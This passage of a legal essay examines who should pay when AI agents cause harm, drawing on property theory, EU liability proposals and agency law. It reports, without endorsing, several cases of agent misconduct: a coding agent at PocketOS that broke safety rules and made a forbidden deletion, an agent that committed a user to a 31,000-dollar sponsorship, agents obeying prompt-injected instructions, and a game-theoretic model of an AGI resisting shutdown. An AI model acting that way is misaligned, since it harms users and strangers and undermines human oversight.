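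Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, similarly distinguishes among cases where the user uses the agent as a pure tool, cases where the two plan together, and "autonomous drift". The paper leaves pure tool cases to the ordinary rules on product defects and warnings. The categories are sensible but may be hard to apply, because a single run can contain more than one. The run at PocketOS began as an assigned task and ended in a forbidden deletion, so a court would have to decide which part to judge.

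### The European Parliament's operator rule

The European Parliament tried to write a keeper rule for AI. On 20 October 2020, it voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for a regulation, according to Parliament's summary of the vote. The draft regulation attached to Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) based liability on control of a risk, which it compared to the position of a car's owner.

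The draft named two kinds of operator. A "frontend operator" has some control over a risk connected with the system and benefits from its operation. A "backend operator" continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. The travel company would be a frontend operator, and a laboratory that hosts and updates the model might be a backend operator. The draft defined control very broadly, to include any action that influences the system's operation and so affects how far it exposes others to risk. The traveller who types a request arguably meets the test too. The draft made users liable only if they were also operators, but it did not explain when a user counts as an operator.

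| | High-risk AI systems | Other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability | Fault, which the operator has to disprove |
| Main ways to avoid liability | Force majeure (an overwhelming outside event), or the victim was solely to blame | The same, or proof of proper care in choosing, setting up, monitoring and updating the system |
| Autonomy defence | Barred | Barred |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | No |
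| Maximum compensation | €2 million for death or injury; €1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm that causes economic loss | Left to national law |
| Time limit | 30 years for injury; usually 10 years for other harm | Left to national law |

The caps would have mattered most in large accidents, because they limited the total owed to everyone harmed by a single operation. Suppose a high-risk agent damaged property belonging to 1,000 businesses in one operation, and each lost €10,000. The losses would total €10 million, but the operator would owe at most €1 million, or €1,000 per business. An agent that can repeat the same mistake across many accounts in minutes could easily cause enough damage to reach such a cap.

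The draft dealt better with the problem of several keepers. A victim could claim the full amount from any operator, subject to the caps, without waiting for the operators to settle their shares. An operator that had paid could recover a share from the others according to how much control each had over the risk. For systems outside the high-risk group, the operator also had to pay for harm caused by an outsider's interference if the outsider could not be traced or had no money, which could have covered some prompt injection attacks.

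It is hard to know how many agents would have faced strict liability, because only systems on an official list would have counted as high-risk at the outset, and the Parliament left the list blank. Under the draft, a high-risk system had to have a significant potential to cause harm that was random and went beyond what people could reasonably expect. An agent with power over critical systems might qualify, but an ordinary booking agent probably would not. The stranger who lost a hotel room might have got nothing whether or not the agent was high-risk, because the draft covered injury, property damage and serious immaterial harm but gave no general right to recover financial losses.

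The Parliament could not turn its draft into law because the Commission normally has to propose EU legislation. In September 2022, the Commission proposed a more modest AI liability directive, which kept national fault-based rules and made them easier to use. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality, so courts could presume a causal link unless the defendant disproved it. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The victim would still have had to establish fault.

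The Commission announced plans to drop the directive in February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The US vice president, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI regulation, but the proposal was already in trouble. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025.

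Some supporters of stronger liability also disliked the directive. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommended strict liability for a single operator of each high-risk system. Bertolini considered the unamended directive worse than none, because it would add complexity, give claimants little help and obstruct better legislation. Under the recommended rule, the victim would sue the party that controls the system and profits from it, and that party could pass some of the cost to others in the chain. Victims would not have to trace a failure to a particular company, but someone would still have to choose the single operator when a laboratory and a travel company both control the system and profit from it.

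The argument resumed in October 2026. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Jozef Síkela, a European commissioner, told the Parliament that national governments had been reluctant to move the directive forward, and pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive as partial substitutes. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had objected in an earlier interview that fines under the Act do not compensate victims.

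Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari argues that the EU already has a full rulebook. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, is right that there is a gap. Product liability law does not fill it for claims against operators, because that law mainly concerns manufacturers. Someone who wants to sue a company for how it ran an agent still has to rely mostly on national law, so a victim in France may get a different result from one in Germany.

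## How do limits on ownership justify duties?

Courts and legislatures made the keeper rules one at a time, for tigers, cars and lifts, and none of them clearly covers software. A more general argument starts from ownership itself. "Bounded ownership" describes ownership as a set of rights that the law limits and to which it attaches duties. The phrase is a description, and courts do not apply it as a doctrine. The argument for extending it to the operators of AI agents combines ideas from several writers, some of whom were not thinking about AI at all:

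1. An operator has rights over its agent. It may use the agent, keep others from using it, profit from its work and shut it down.
2. The law never grants rights like these without limits.
3. Whoever controls a thing and profits from it is usually best placed to stop it from doing harm.
4. The operator should therefore owe duties to prevent harm, and those duties should grow with its control.

The claims about rights and limits describe existing law fairly well. Whether the operator is best placed to prevent harm depends on the facts of each case. The conclusion is a proposal about what the law should be.

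### Honoré's elements of ownership

In his 1961 essay "Ownership", the Oxford lawyer Tony Honoré listed eleven "incidents", or standard elements, of ownership in a developed legal system. The *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)* (2012) describes him as an authority on Roman law and legal causation. Six of the incidents are rights: to possess the thing, use it, decide who else may use it, keep the income from it, sell or destroy it, and not have it taken away. Ownership also has no end date and can pass to heirs, and rights granted to others return to the owner when they expire. The last two incidents are burdens: creditors can seize the thing to satisfy the owner's debts, and the owner may not use it harmfully.

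Honoré did not think an owner needed all eleven elements. This matters for AI agents because several companies usually divide them among themselves. In the flight-booking example, suppose the laboratory hosts the model and the travel company wrote the software around it.

| Element | In the flight-booking example | Who mainly has it |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Holding the model's weights | Laboratory |
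| Possession | Holding the agent's passwords and accounts | Travel company |
| Use | Putting the agent to work on bookings | Travel company |
| Management | Deciding who may use the agent, and with which tools | Travel company, within the laboratory's licence terms |
| Income | Commission on tickets | Travel company |
| Income | Fees for running the model | Laboratory |
| Power to sell, change or destroy | Deleting or replacing the thing | Laboratory for the model, travel company for its own software |

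In Honoré's examples of harmful use, a car's owner may not run a neighbour down, and a landowner may not put up a building that collapses onto the land next door. The building is the better comparison for an AI agent because the landowner does not direct the collapse, whereas a driver steers the car. Similarly, the travel company did not choose to cancel a stranger's hotel room, but it set up the software that cancelled it.

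Honoré thought ownership without this limit would be a destructive force. But he was mainly describing how legal systems treat owners, and a court can't determine from his list whether owners should owe more than they already do.

### Alexander's social obligation

In *The Social-Obligation Norm in American Property Law* (2009), Cornell property scholar Gregory Alexander tries to justify owners' duties. He begins with the old maxim that people must use their land in a way that does not injure the land of others. Classical liberal writers think owners owe little else, apart from helping to pay for public goods such as policing and defence. Alexander considers that view incomplete because American law already requires more. For example, landlords must keep homes habitable, and home sellers must tell buyers about defects they know of.

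Alexander (2013), in *Ownership and Obligations*, says that the basic purpose of property is to enable people to flourish. He follows the economist Amartya Sen in judging people's lives by what they are able to do, not by what they have. In his theory, people need certain capabilities to live well, including health, freedom, practical reasoning and a social life. Nobody develops these alone, because children depend on the adults who raise and teach them, and adults depend on institutions such as public debate. Alexander argues that anyone who values their own chance to flourish must, to be consistent, value other people's too. Everyone therefore owes some support to the communities that make flourishing possible, and owners owe part of that support through their property.

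If Alexander is right, an owner's duties are part of ownership itself. The law recognises property because property serves human flourishing, so there is no reason for the law to recognise a claim that defeats that purpose.

Alexander writes mostly about land and does not apply his norm to AI operators, so that extension is an inference. He does not define the norm's precise scope, and he says it would be "sheer nonsense" to claim that American law fully adopts it. Courts apply it only sporadically and without naming it. He also leaves open how a theory of human flourishing should treat companies, which most operators are. But he clearly thinks companies can have obligations, since he argues that drug companies with patents on HIV medicines should make them available to people in poor countries who cannot afford the normal price.

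The old maxim is enough to justify a duty to the stranger who lost a hotel room, since the agent damaged someone else's interests. Alexander's theory could add duties to act. Suppose the travel company discovers that its agent has cancelled 40 other bookings and that the guests haven't noticed. The maxim requires the company to stop the agent, and Alexander's theory would plausibly also require it to warn the guests. Ordinary negligence law might require the same warning because the company created the danger, so the practical difference may be small.

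Alexander discusses *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* (1997), in which a company delivered a mobile home across a couple's snow-covered field, although they had protested and another route was available. The jury awarded $1 for the trespass and $100,000 in punitive damages, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Alexander agrees with the result because the couple's security in their home mattered much more than a slightly cheaper delivery. AI agents commonly take similar shortcuts, such as using a stray password because it is the quickest way to finish a task. However, Steenberg's staff knew that the owners had refused, and a court would probably want evidence that an operator had similar knowledge before punishing it.

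### Why duties might grow with control

The claim that the operator is best placed to prevent harm comes more from work on liability than from property theory. It underlies the European Parliament's draft operator rule and Bertolini's strict liability proposal. Another argument, based on fairness, is that whoever benefits from a thing should pay for the harm it causes. The two arguments can lead to different companies being held responsible. For example, a laboratory might earn a fee every time the travel company's agent runs but not control which tools the agent can use.

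A New Jersey case supports the idea that an owner's duties can vary by degree. An Atlantic City casino excluded Ken Uston, a blackjack player well known for counting cards, or keeping track of those already dealt. In 1982 the state's Supreme Court ruled for Uston, reasoning that "the more private property is devoted to public use", the more it must accommodate the public's rights. Alexander (2009), in *The Complex Core of Property*, uses the case to answer the property scholar Henry Smith. Smith argues that the right to exclude is the core of property, partly because large numbers of strangers can easily follow a simple rule against trespass and theft. Alexander replies that the core is more complex, and that the New Jersey cases limit the right to exclude in a reasonably predictable way.

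The *Uston* scale measures public use, which is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. A payroll agent that never deals with the public could still wipe a supplier's files. The Australian case *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994) fits better, and *Law at the Speed of AI* cites it for the principle that the care required rises with the danger. The port authority owned a building in Tasmania where General Jones stored frozen vegetables. The authority's contractors welded near cartons of flammable insulation, and the resulting fire destroyed the vegetables. The High Court held the authority liable for the contractors' carelessness because the authority had used its control of the premises to allow a dangerous activity there.

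By analogy, an operator that gives an agent access to a production database should take more care than one whose agent only reads public web pages, and it should not avoid liability by blaming the contractor who set up the access. No court has yet extended *Burnie* this far.

If duties depend on control, a company could try to reduce its duties by giving up control, for example by removing approval steps or no longer keeping logs. Courts would therefore have to ask how much control the company could reasonably have kept. *Burnie* supports this approach, because the port authority could have insisted on safer welding even though its contractors did the work.

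The ownership argument matters more when a legislature wants to impose a new duty than when negligence law can already reach the same result, as it may under the ordinary care that California's Civil Code requires in managing one's property. A company might object that the new duty takes away its property. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a state must compensate a landowner if a regulation makes the land worthless, unless traditional law already prohibited the planned use. An AI company might make the same objection to a law that requires it to shut down a dangerous agent. On Alexander's account, the company would lose nothing it was ever entitled to. It would probably also struggle under *Lucas*, because Justice Scalia distinguished land from personal property, which he warned new regulation might make economically worthless.

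### Lords and tenants

Property law can divide ownership of one thing among several people. Under feudal tenure, for example, a lord and a tenant held different rights in the same field. The tenant farmed it and owed rent or services, and the lord owed the tenant protection.

*Reclaiming Feudalism for the Technological Era* (Kreiczer-Levy, 2023) argues that traditional personal property law deals badly with robots and other AI-capable assets because the manufacturer keeps control after the sale. It proposes two models for regulating the relationship between manufacturer and user, a "connection model" and a "competition model", and stresses collaboration, data ownership and consumer protection.

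If an agent were treated as shared property, the parties sharing it would also share duties. Suppose the laboratory updates its model overnight, and the next morning the booking agent starts buying non-refundable fares. It is hard to blame the travel company for the first few bookings, since it changed nothing, or the laboratory for failing to notice them, since only the travel company can see them. A sensible division would require the laboratory to test and announce each update, and the travel company to check the agent's work afterwards.

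This describes how companies run agents better than the picture of a sole owner does. But lords and tenants owed feudal duties mainly to each other, and the stranger who lost a hotel room is neither. The stranger would still have to find out which company had failed, as with the French split between structure and behaviour.

### Owners and guardians

Legal relationships other than ownership can also put someone in charge of a thing. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can split up to solve practical problems. They do not ask whether an AI is conscious. Two of their examples, a river and a ship, lead to very different duties.

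In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people. In Māori legal thought, the river has shaped their lives for generations, and they owe it guardianship in return. An owner starts with rights, which duties then limit, whereas a guardian has powers only in order to carry out a duty. Leibo and colleagues imagine people feeling a similar obligation to an AI that was trained on a dead relative's diaries and messages and had advised the family for decades.

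Guardianship would be a poor model for a commercial AI agent. A guardian owes loyalty to its ward, so a travel company that was the guardian of its booking agent would owe loyalty to the software. That duty would not help the stranger who lost a hotel room, and it could give the company a reason to hesitate before shutting the agent down.

Maritime law allows a claimant to sue a ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it if the owner does not appear. The rule exists because ships can do enormous damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could similarly seize an agent's working funds or "arrest" its software. Their proposal is mainly for agents without an identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies.

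A victim who knows who the operator is will usually be better off suing the operator than the agent, because the agent's account may hold very little. Seizing an agent may also be less effective than seizing a ship, which is expensive and hard to copy, because the operator may be able to start another copy of the agent within minutes.

### Agents that create agents

Agents can start other agents without anyone telling them to, and the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns the new ones. If duties follow ownership, nobody would owe duties for them either. Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that old property rules can assign an owner. Under one such rule, accession, the owner of a thing also owns what comes from it or becomes attached to it, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. If the travel company's agent created a second agent to watch for cheaper fares,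 the company would own both.

Accession works while someone can trace an agent to its origin. When no one can, Fagan argues that if the agent runs on a server only one person or company uses, that party should own it. If it runs on a large cloud service, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody should own it, much as the first person to catch a wild animal can keep it.

Fagan focuses on taxes and productive use, but adding liability for past harm would change the incentive to claim an agent. Suppose an abandoned newsletter agent earns $500 a month after paying for its servers. Someone would probably want to claim it, but nobody would if the new owner had to pay $50,000 owed to people the agent had defamed. Lawmakers could free the new owner from those claims, but that would leave the victims unpaid. Fagan proposes bounties for cases in which taking ownership costs more than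 it is worth. A bounty might get a dangerous agent under control, but it would not compensate anyone for earlier harm.

Accession also does not stop a company from deliberately giving up an agent. Cowen asks why anyone would own an AI and pay tax on it if they could program it to serve them and then renounce ownership. A company might do the same to avoid liability. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar abandonment in *Wyandotte Transportation v. United States* (1967). A barge carrying over two million pounds of liquid chlorine had sunk in the Mississippi in 1961, and its owner abandoned it. The government retrieved the chlorine at a cost of about $3 million. The Court held that the government could recover such costs from a party whose negligence had caused the sinking. A court could reason in the same way about an operator that sets a dangerous agent running and then disowns it.

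### The off switch and the mandate

Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes two powers that people often confuse. A mandate is the authority to act for someone, who can revoke it. Ownership is meant in an operational sense, in which the owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. A vendor may run an agent while a customer holds the mandate. In the flight-booking example, the traveller can withdraw the request, but only the travel company can switch off the agent.

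This definition of ownership suits the argument because it depends on control, not legal title. Dias Ferreira's account of responsibility is less helpful to victims. The agent answers to the person who gave the mandate while it is in force, and the owner is responsible when nobody holds a mandate. This is a reasonable account of whose wishes the agent should follow, but as a rule about compensation it could make the traveller, who does not control the agent's tools, pay for the stranger's hotel room.

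The travel company should therefore keep its duties to strangers while it works for a customer. Dias Ferreira's view is compatible with this, since he wants every agent to have an identifiable owner with effective power to shut it down.

### Operators that rent their agents

Many operators do not own the software they run. *Servitised Property and Personality* describes business models that replace ownership with contractual access to a service, as Microsoft 365 and Adobe Creative Cloud do. A company that rents an agent by the month could say that an argument about ownership does not apply to it.

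The argument depends on the operator having the rights needed to prevent harm, which a renter can have without owning the agent. Leibo and colleagues draw on research by the political scientists Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, who showed that people can hold some property rights without others, such as the right to use land but not to sell it. Each right can carry its own duty. A travel company that rents an agent can choose the agent's tools and cap its spending, so it should do both carefully. The company cannot retrain the model, so it should have no duty to do so, but it could test the agent before using it and stop renting it if the tests went badly. The keeper rules in England and France already cover people other than owners.

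The objection still has some force when a rental contract leaves the customer almost no control. A small hotel that subscribes to a booking agent whose tools it cannot change and whose logs it cannot read may have little power beyond cancelling the subscription. In that case the vendor is the operator in substance and should owe most of the duties.

### How much care?

A limit on ownership shows that a duty exists but not how demanding it is. Alexander quotes the property scholar Joseph Singer, who observes that everyone knows owners may not use their property to harm others, but that it is hard to define what this means. Even if the travel company knows its rights are limited, it still doesn't know whether to check every cancellation, one in a hundred or none.

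Negligence law compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, which requires figures that neither Honoré nor Alexander provides. Suppose a confirmation step costs the travel company $20,000 a year and would prevent 500 wrongful cancellations, each of which costs somebody $200. The step would prevent $100,000 of harm, so a careful company would add it. If it prevented only 50 cancellations, it would prevent $10,000 of harm, and the case for adding it would be much weaker.

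Rules could also specify some precautions in advance. *Whose Robot Is It Anyway*, a 2020 article on AI-based robots, proposes preset levels of care for designers, operators and users, including duties to monitor a robot, fit it with emergency brakes and keep its software patched. A party that ignored these rules would be presumed negligent; otherwise, only the ordinary law would apply. Operators would know what was required of them with more certainty than under a general duty that grows with control.

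The property argument also does not settle whether an operator that took every reasonable precaution should still pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats strict liability for the company that deploys an agent as an open question, and warns that companies may avoid agents altogether if they cannot manage or insure the risk. Bounded ownership can at most identify a likely defendant and a reason to hold it accountable. The standard of care has to come from tort law or a statute.

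### Does property language favour companies?

Treating an AI agent as property might strengthen the companies that the argument is supposed to restrain. In *AI, labour and property*, Pecile (2025) argues that an absolute and individualistic idea of property already helps companies extract and keep workers' knowledge. For example, couriers directed by a platform's software produce data that the company treats as its own, and they often cannot see how the software judges them. Pecile would divide property rights so that users and workers hold some of them, and asks whether communities could manage AI as a commons, a resource that belongs to neither the market nor the state.

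People harmed by AI agents have a similar problem. The stranger who lost a hotel room needs the agent's logs to prove carelessness, but the travel company can refuse to share them, citing its right to exclude others from its property. The more absolute this right is, the harder it is for the stranger to prove the claim.

But property can also serve people who don't run the system. Fairfield (2017), in *The internet of things is sending us back to the Middle Ages*, urges consumers to reclaim ownership of their smart devices from "digital barons", including the right to repair and modify them. Bounded ownership is also not the absolute property that Pecile criticises. If the law limits an owner's right to exclude, it can require the travel company to hand over the logs after an accident.

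Whether the language of ownership helps or harms therefore depends on whether lawmakers write down the limits. A company told only that it owns its agent will emphasise its rights, and Alexander concedes that American courts have never systematically worked out owners' obligations. Pecile's commons would still need duties. If a community of couriers ran a dispatch agent together and the agent injured someone, the victim would still need a person or organisation to sue.

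### What if an agent had interests?

The argument treats an agent as a thing, but some people think an AI system could one day have interests. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving some AI systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs. The proposal is based on human safety and does not depend on whether an AI can suffer. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper describes as systems at least as smart as humans and able to pursue high-level goals through long and complex plans.

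Salib and Goldstein start from the fact that companies own the AI systems they create. A company has a strong incentive to shut down or reprogram an AGI whose goals differ from its own, because a system that shares 40% of its goals is worth much less to it than a replacement that shares 80%. An AGI that expects this has a reason to resist or strike first. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. The invented numbers below illustrate this, with the human payoff first in each pair.

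| | AGI stays peaceful | AGI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AGI stays peaceful, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If the AGI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. The AGI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

Enforceable contracts would let the two sides trade. Humans might offer computing power, for example, in exchange for a cancer cure. If trade added 5 to each side's payoff from peace, both would get 8 by staying peaceful, while attacking a peaceful partner would still bring only 4. Peace would then be stable, but in this example so would mutual attack, since neither side would want to be the only one to stop fighting. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not solve every problem.

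They doubt that a bare right not to be shut down would work, because humans could not credibly promise to honour it as AI became more capable. They also doubt that the law could simply impose duties on an AGI, since further punishment would hardly deter a system that already expected its owner to switch it off. Punishment could deter an AGI that had property and contracts to lose.

If an AI agent has interests, that seriously challenges the idea that its operator should have complete control over it, but the operator would still have duties to strangers. Animals have interests, and the law limits what owners may do to them, yet a dog's owner can still be liable when the dog bites someone. An operator could likewise owe duties about how it treats an agent and separate duties to the people the agent might harm.

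The two kinds of duty could conflict over whether the operator may shut the agent down. If an agent had a right to keep running, or a contract requiring its operator to keep it running, the operator might lose its most reliable means of preventing harm. It would then be unfair to hold the operator fully responsible for the agent's later actions. A law that gave agents such rights would have to let operators stop them in an emergency, or make someone else pay for the damage, perhaps the agent from its own property.

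## When do agency rules bind the operator?

Ownership rules deal with harm such as dog bites, so they are little help when an AI agent makes a promise, such as an order for 200 hotel rooms on its operator's account. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, has dealt with such promises for centuries. A clerk's signature can commit the clerk's employer to a contract, and under a related rule the employer can owe compensation for harm the clerk causes.

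Contracts and harm need separate treatment because an operator can owe money under a deal that injured nobody, and an agent can harm someone who never made a contract with the operator, such as a stranger whose hotel room it cancels.

### Why software is not a legal agent

In the Restatement definition Kolt quotes, agency arises when one person "manifests assent" to a second person acting on the first's behalf and under the first's control, and the second person agrees. For example, when a travel company hires a booking clerk, it offers the job, the clerk accepts, and the company can tell the clerk at any time which airlines to avoid. The clerk must also be loyal to the company while doing the job.

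Software easily meets the control part of this test. An operator often has more control over an AI agent than over a clerk, because the operator can read every message and switch the agent off. Software can also meet the assent part, though less obviously, because courts usually judge assent by outward words and conduct, and an AI agent will readily reply that it accepts a task. The obstacle is the word "person", which the Restatement reserves for those who can hold rights and owe obligations. An AI agent that accepts a task therefore takes on no obligation that anyone could enforce.

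A Restatement comment calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", but Kolt points out that it is qualified by the words "at present" and cites only one article in support. Scholars have argued for decades about whether agency law should apply to software. Scherer thinks agency law suits AI because it already accounts for agents who use discretion and sometimes disobey. Simon Chesterman replies that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's authority, so agency law stops helping just when software escapes its user's direction. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the case for applying agency law grows with the software's autonomy. If Chesterman is right, their approach would apply agency law most fully to the most autonomous software, where it protects victims least.

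### Authority to make a contract

An agent can bind its principal through actual authority, which comes from what the principal tells the agent, or through apparent authority, which comes from what the principal leads outsiders to believe. Suppose the travel company privately tells its clerk never to spend more than $5,000, but gives her the title of purchasing manager. If she orders $8,000 of seats, she has no actual authority, but the airline can probably hold the company to the deal because of her title. The airline could not have relied on her own claim that she was allowed to spend $8,000. A principal can also ratify a deal afterwards, as the company would if it knowingly kept the seats.

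Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. A court cannot sensibly investigate the beliefs of software, but it could ask how a competent human assistant would have understood the same instructions. That question will sometimes be difficult to answer. Kolt discusses a user who gives an agent $100,000 and asks it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The instruction surely allows the agent to buy inventory but presumably not to use fake reviews, even though the user did not mention them.

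Apparent authority is easier to apply to AI agents because it depends on the principal's conduct and the outsider's belief. A company that puts an agent on its website to sell tickets is telling customers that the agent can sell them. If the standing instructions forbid discounts above 10% and the agent offers 20%, the customer has no way of knowing about the limit, just as the airline did not know about the clerk's limit. Apparent authority would protect a customer in a position similar to Jake Moffatt's who accepted an offer, although Moffatt's own claim against Air Canada succeeded on the ground of negligent misrepresentation.

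### The Davos sponsorship

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Yao recounts the case from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Overnight, the agent wrote to people involved in the event, bargained with a Swiss businessman, and accepted a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

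Under American agency rules, Heyneman would have had a good defence to a claim for the full 24,000 francs. He had asked for access to the event, which might cover a small registration fee but is much harder to read as covering a five-figure sponsorship. Yao accepts that, because the request was broad, ordinary language about authority can support either reading. The argument from apparent authority also looks weak. By letting the agent write on his behalf, Heyneman suggested that it could set up meetings, but the agent's own assurance that it could commit $31,000 would not count. He also refused the deal promptly, so he did not ratify it.

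That would leave the businessman without a remedy that agency law normally provides. A human assistant who claims authority she does not have can be personally liable to the other side, because the law treats her as having promised that her authority was real. A court cannot enforce such a promise against software, so the businessman would bear the loss himself unless he could recover from Heyneman or from the company that supplied the agent.

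In this case the agent acted for its user, so the user was the natural principal and the operator was not a party to the deal. Yao would still make the developer or deployer pay if it let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or an approval step, and would partly blame a user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to pay. A company that runs a purchasing agent for itself is in a weaker position than Heyneman. It is the principal and it set the agent's permissions, so it can shift the loss only by claiming against its supplier.

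### Contracts that no human reads

American legislatures dealt with automated contracts long before language models. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, and Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in 2000. Both use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under the uniform act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or saw the terms, so Heyneman could not have escaped the sponsorship by proving alone that he was asleep.

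E-SIGN prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute does not explain when that is so, and there are two plausible answers:

- **The agent is a tool.** Whatever it signs, its user has signed. Heyneman owes 24,000 francs unless another rule of contract law rescues him.
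- **The agent is like a representative.** Its signature counts only within its actual or apparent authority. Heyneman probably owes nothing.

The official comments to the uniform act favour the tool view, under which the user's intention comes from programming and using the machine. This makes sense for a program that orders more paper whenever stock falls below 50 boxes, because whoever set the rule agreed to each order in advance, but less sense for an agent that decides overnight to buy a sponsorship. The drafters foresaw software that would act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition.

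For companies that sell through agents, the two views will often give the same answer. If the travel company's agent sells a $100 suitcase for $50, a customer could reasonably think it was on sale, and the company would probably have to honour the price on either view. If the agent sells it for $1, ordinary contract law lets the company argue that the customer must have recognised the mistake. Some companies accept the loss. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a chief executive who honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted.

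The uniform act's special rule for mistakes protects the person dealing with a company's agent. A traveller who types 11 rooms instead of 1 can cancel if the agent gave no chance to correct the error and the traveller reports it promptly and has not benefited from the booking. The company has no matching right to undo its own agent's mistake.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered whose knowledge matters when computer programs make trades without human involvement. A trading program had sold the cryptocurrency ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate, after a fault cut off price data on the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he had not been trying to exploit such an error, and held the exchange in breach of contract.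 The majority relied on the program being deterministic, meaning it did exactly what the programmer had written. Nobody writes an AI agent's prices in advance, so a court would have to consider something else, perhaps what the operator knew when it set the agent's instructions or when it saw the deal.

### When an employer pays for a worker's wrong

Contract rules do not help the stranger who lost a hotel room. A more useful comparison is with employers, who are vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. They are not usually liable for the wrongs of independent contractors. Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor depends mostly on whether the hiring party can control how the work is done, as well as what it should achieve.

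Anat Lior proposed in 2020 that the law treat AI systems as servants of the people and companies that use them. This would help the stranger, who would have to show only that the agent had done wrong while working for the travel company, not that the company had been careless in setting it up.

But vicarious liability requires a wrong by the worker, and software has no legal duties to breach. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offered a way around this in 2024. They argue that because AI has no intentions, the law should use objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. In their view, a company should not get a lower standard of care by replacing a person with software. A court could therefore hold the travel company liable if a human clerk who cancelled the room would have been careless.

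The method works less well for wrongs that depend on a state of mind. A salesperson who knowingly invents a discount to close a sale may commit fraud, but nobody can show that software knew, in the sense fraud law requires, that its statement was false. Under an objective standard, liability would depend on whether the company took reasonable care to prevent false statements, not on what the software knew. That gives the customer a claim, though probably a weaker one than fraud, which can bring punitive damages.

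### What would count as leaving the job?

An employer is usually not vicariously liable when a worker has strayed far from the job. Lawyers distinguish a detour, such as a courier stopping for coffee, from a "frolic", such as the same courier driving 80 kilometres to visit a friend. If the courier hits someone, the employer is probably liable during the detour but probably not during the frolic.

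Under the Restatement, an employee's act is outside the scope of employment when it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An AI agent has no personal errands to run, and most of its mistakes arise from tasks that somebody gave it. If courts applied this test literally, operators would almost never escape liability.

Operators would not escape liability just because an agent disobeyed their instructions. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had ordered its drivers in writing not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver disobeyed, and the company had to pay for the damage because he was still doing his job of driving its bus. The coding agent at PocketOS looks much like that driver, because it broke explicit safety rules while trying to finish its task.

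Courts could adopt a different test for software. The table applies four candidate tests to the cancelled hotel room and to a prompt injection attack in which an outsider tricks an agent into sending them money.

| Possible sign of departure | Agent cancels a stranger's room to make space for its user | Agent pays an outsider who planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| It broke an instruction | Only if the operator had forbidden such cancellations | Probably |
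| It exceeded the access it had | No, if the operator had given it that access | Often not |
| It stopped pursuing the assigned goal | No | Yes |
| The harm was not a typical risk of this work | No | No, because the attack is well known |

The instruction test would reward operators for writing long lists of prohibitions without enforcing them. The access test would give operators a better incentive, to grant narrow permissions, but it would leave victims without compensation when an agent got past those limits. A test based on the assigned goal is closest to the idea of a frolic, but it would excuse an operator that had ignored an obvious risk of prompt injection.

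A test based on typical risks seems the most suitable for AI agents because it doesn't depend on the worker's motives. American courts already use a version of it. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned some wheels on the dry dock where it was under repair and flooded part of the dock. Although he was not serving any purpose of his employer, the court held the government liable because damage by crew members coming and going was a foreseeable risk of keeping the ship there. Operators and victims would argue about which risks are typical of a technology that changes every few months, but incident reports and test results would give courts some evidence.

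### Yao's three types of interaction

Yao prefers to classify interactions by how the human's plan relates to the software's actions. This gives three types, one of which has two forms.

| Type | How human and software divide the work | Example | Closest existing law |
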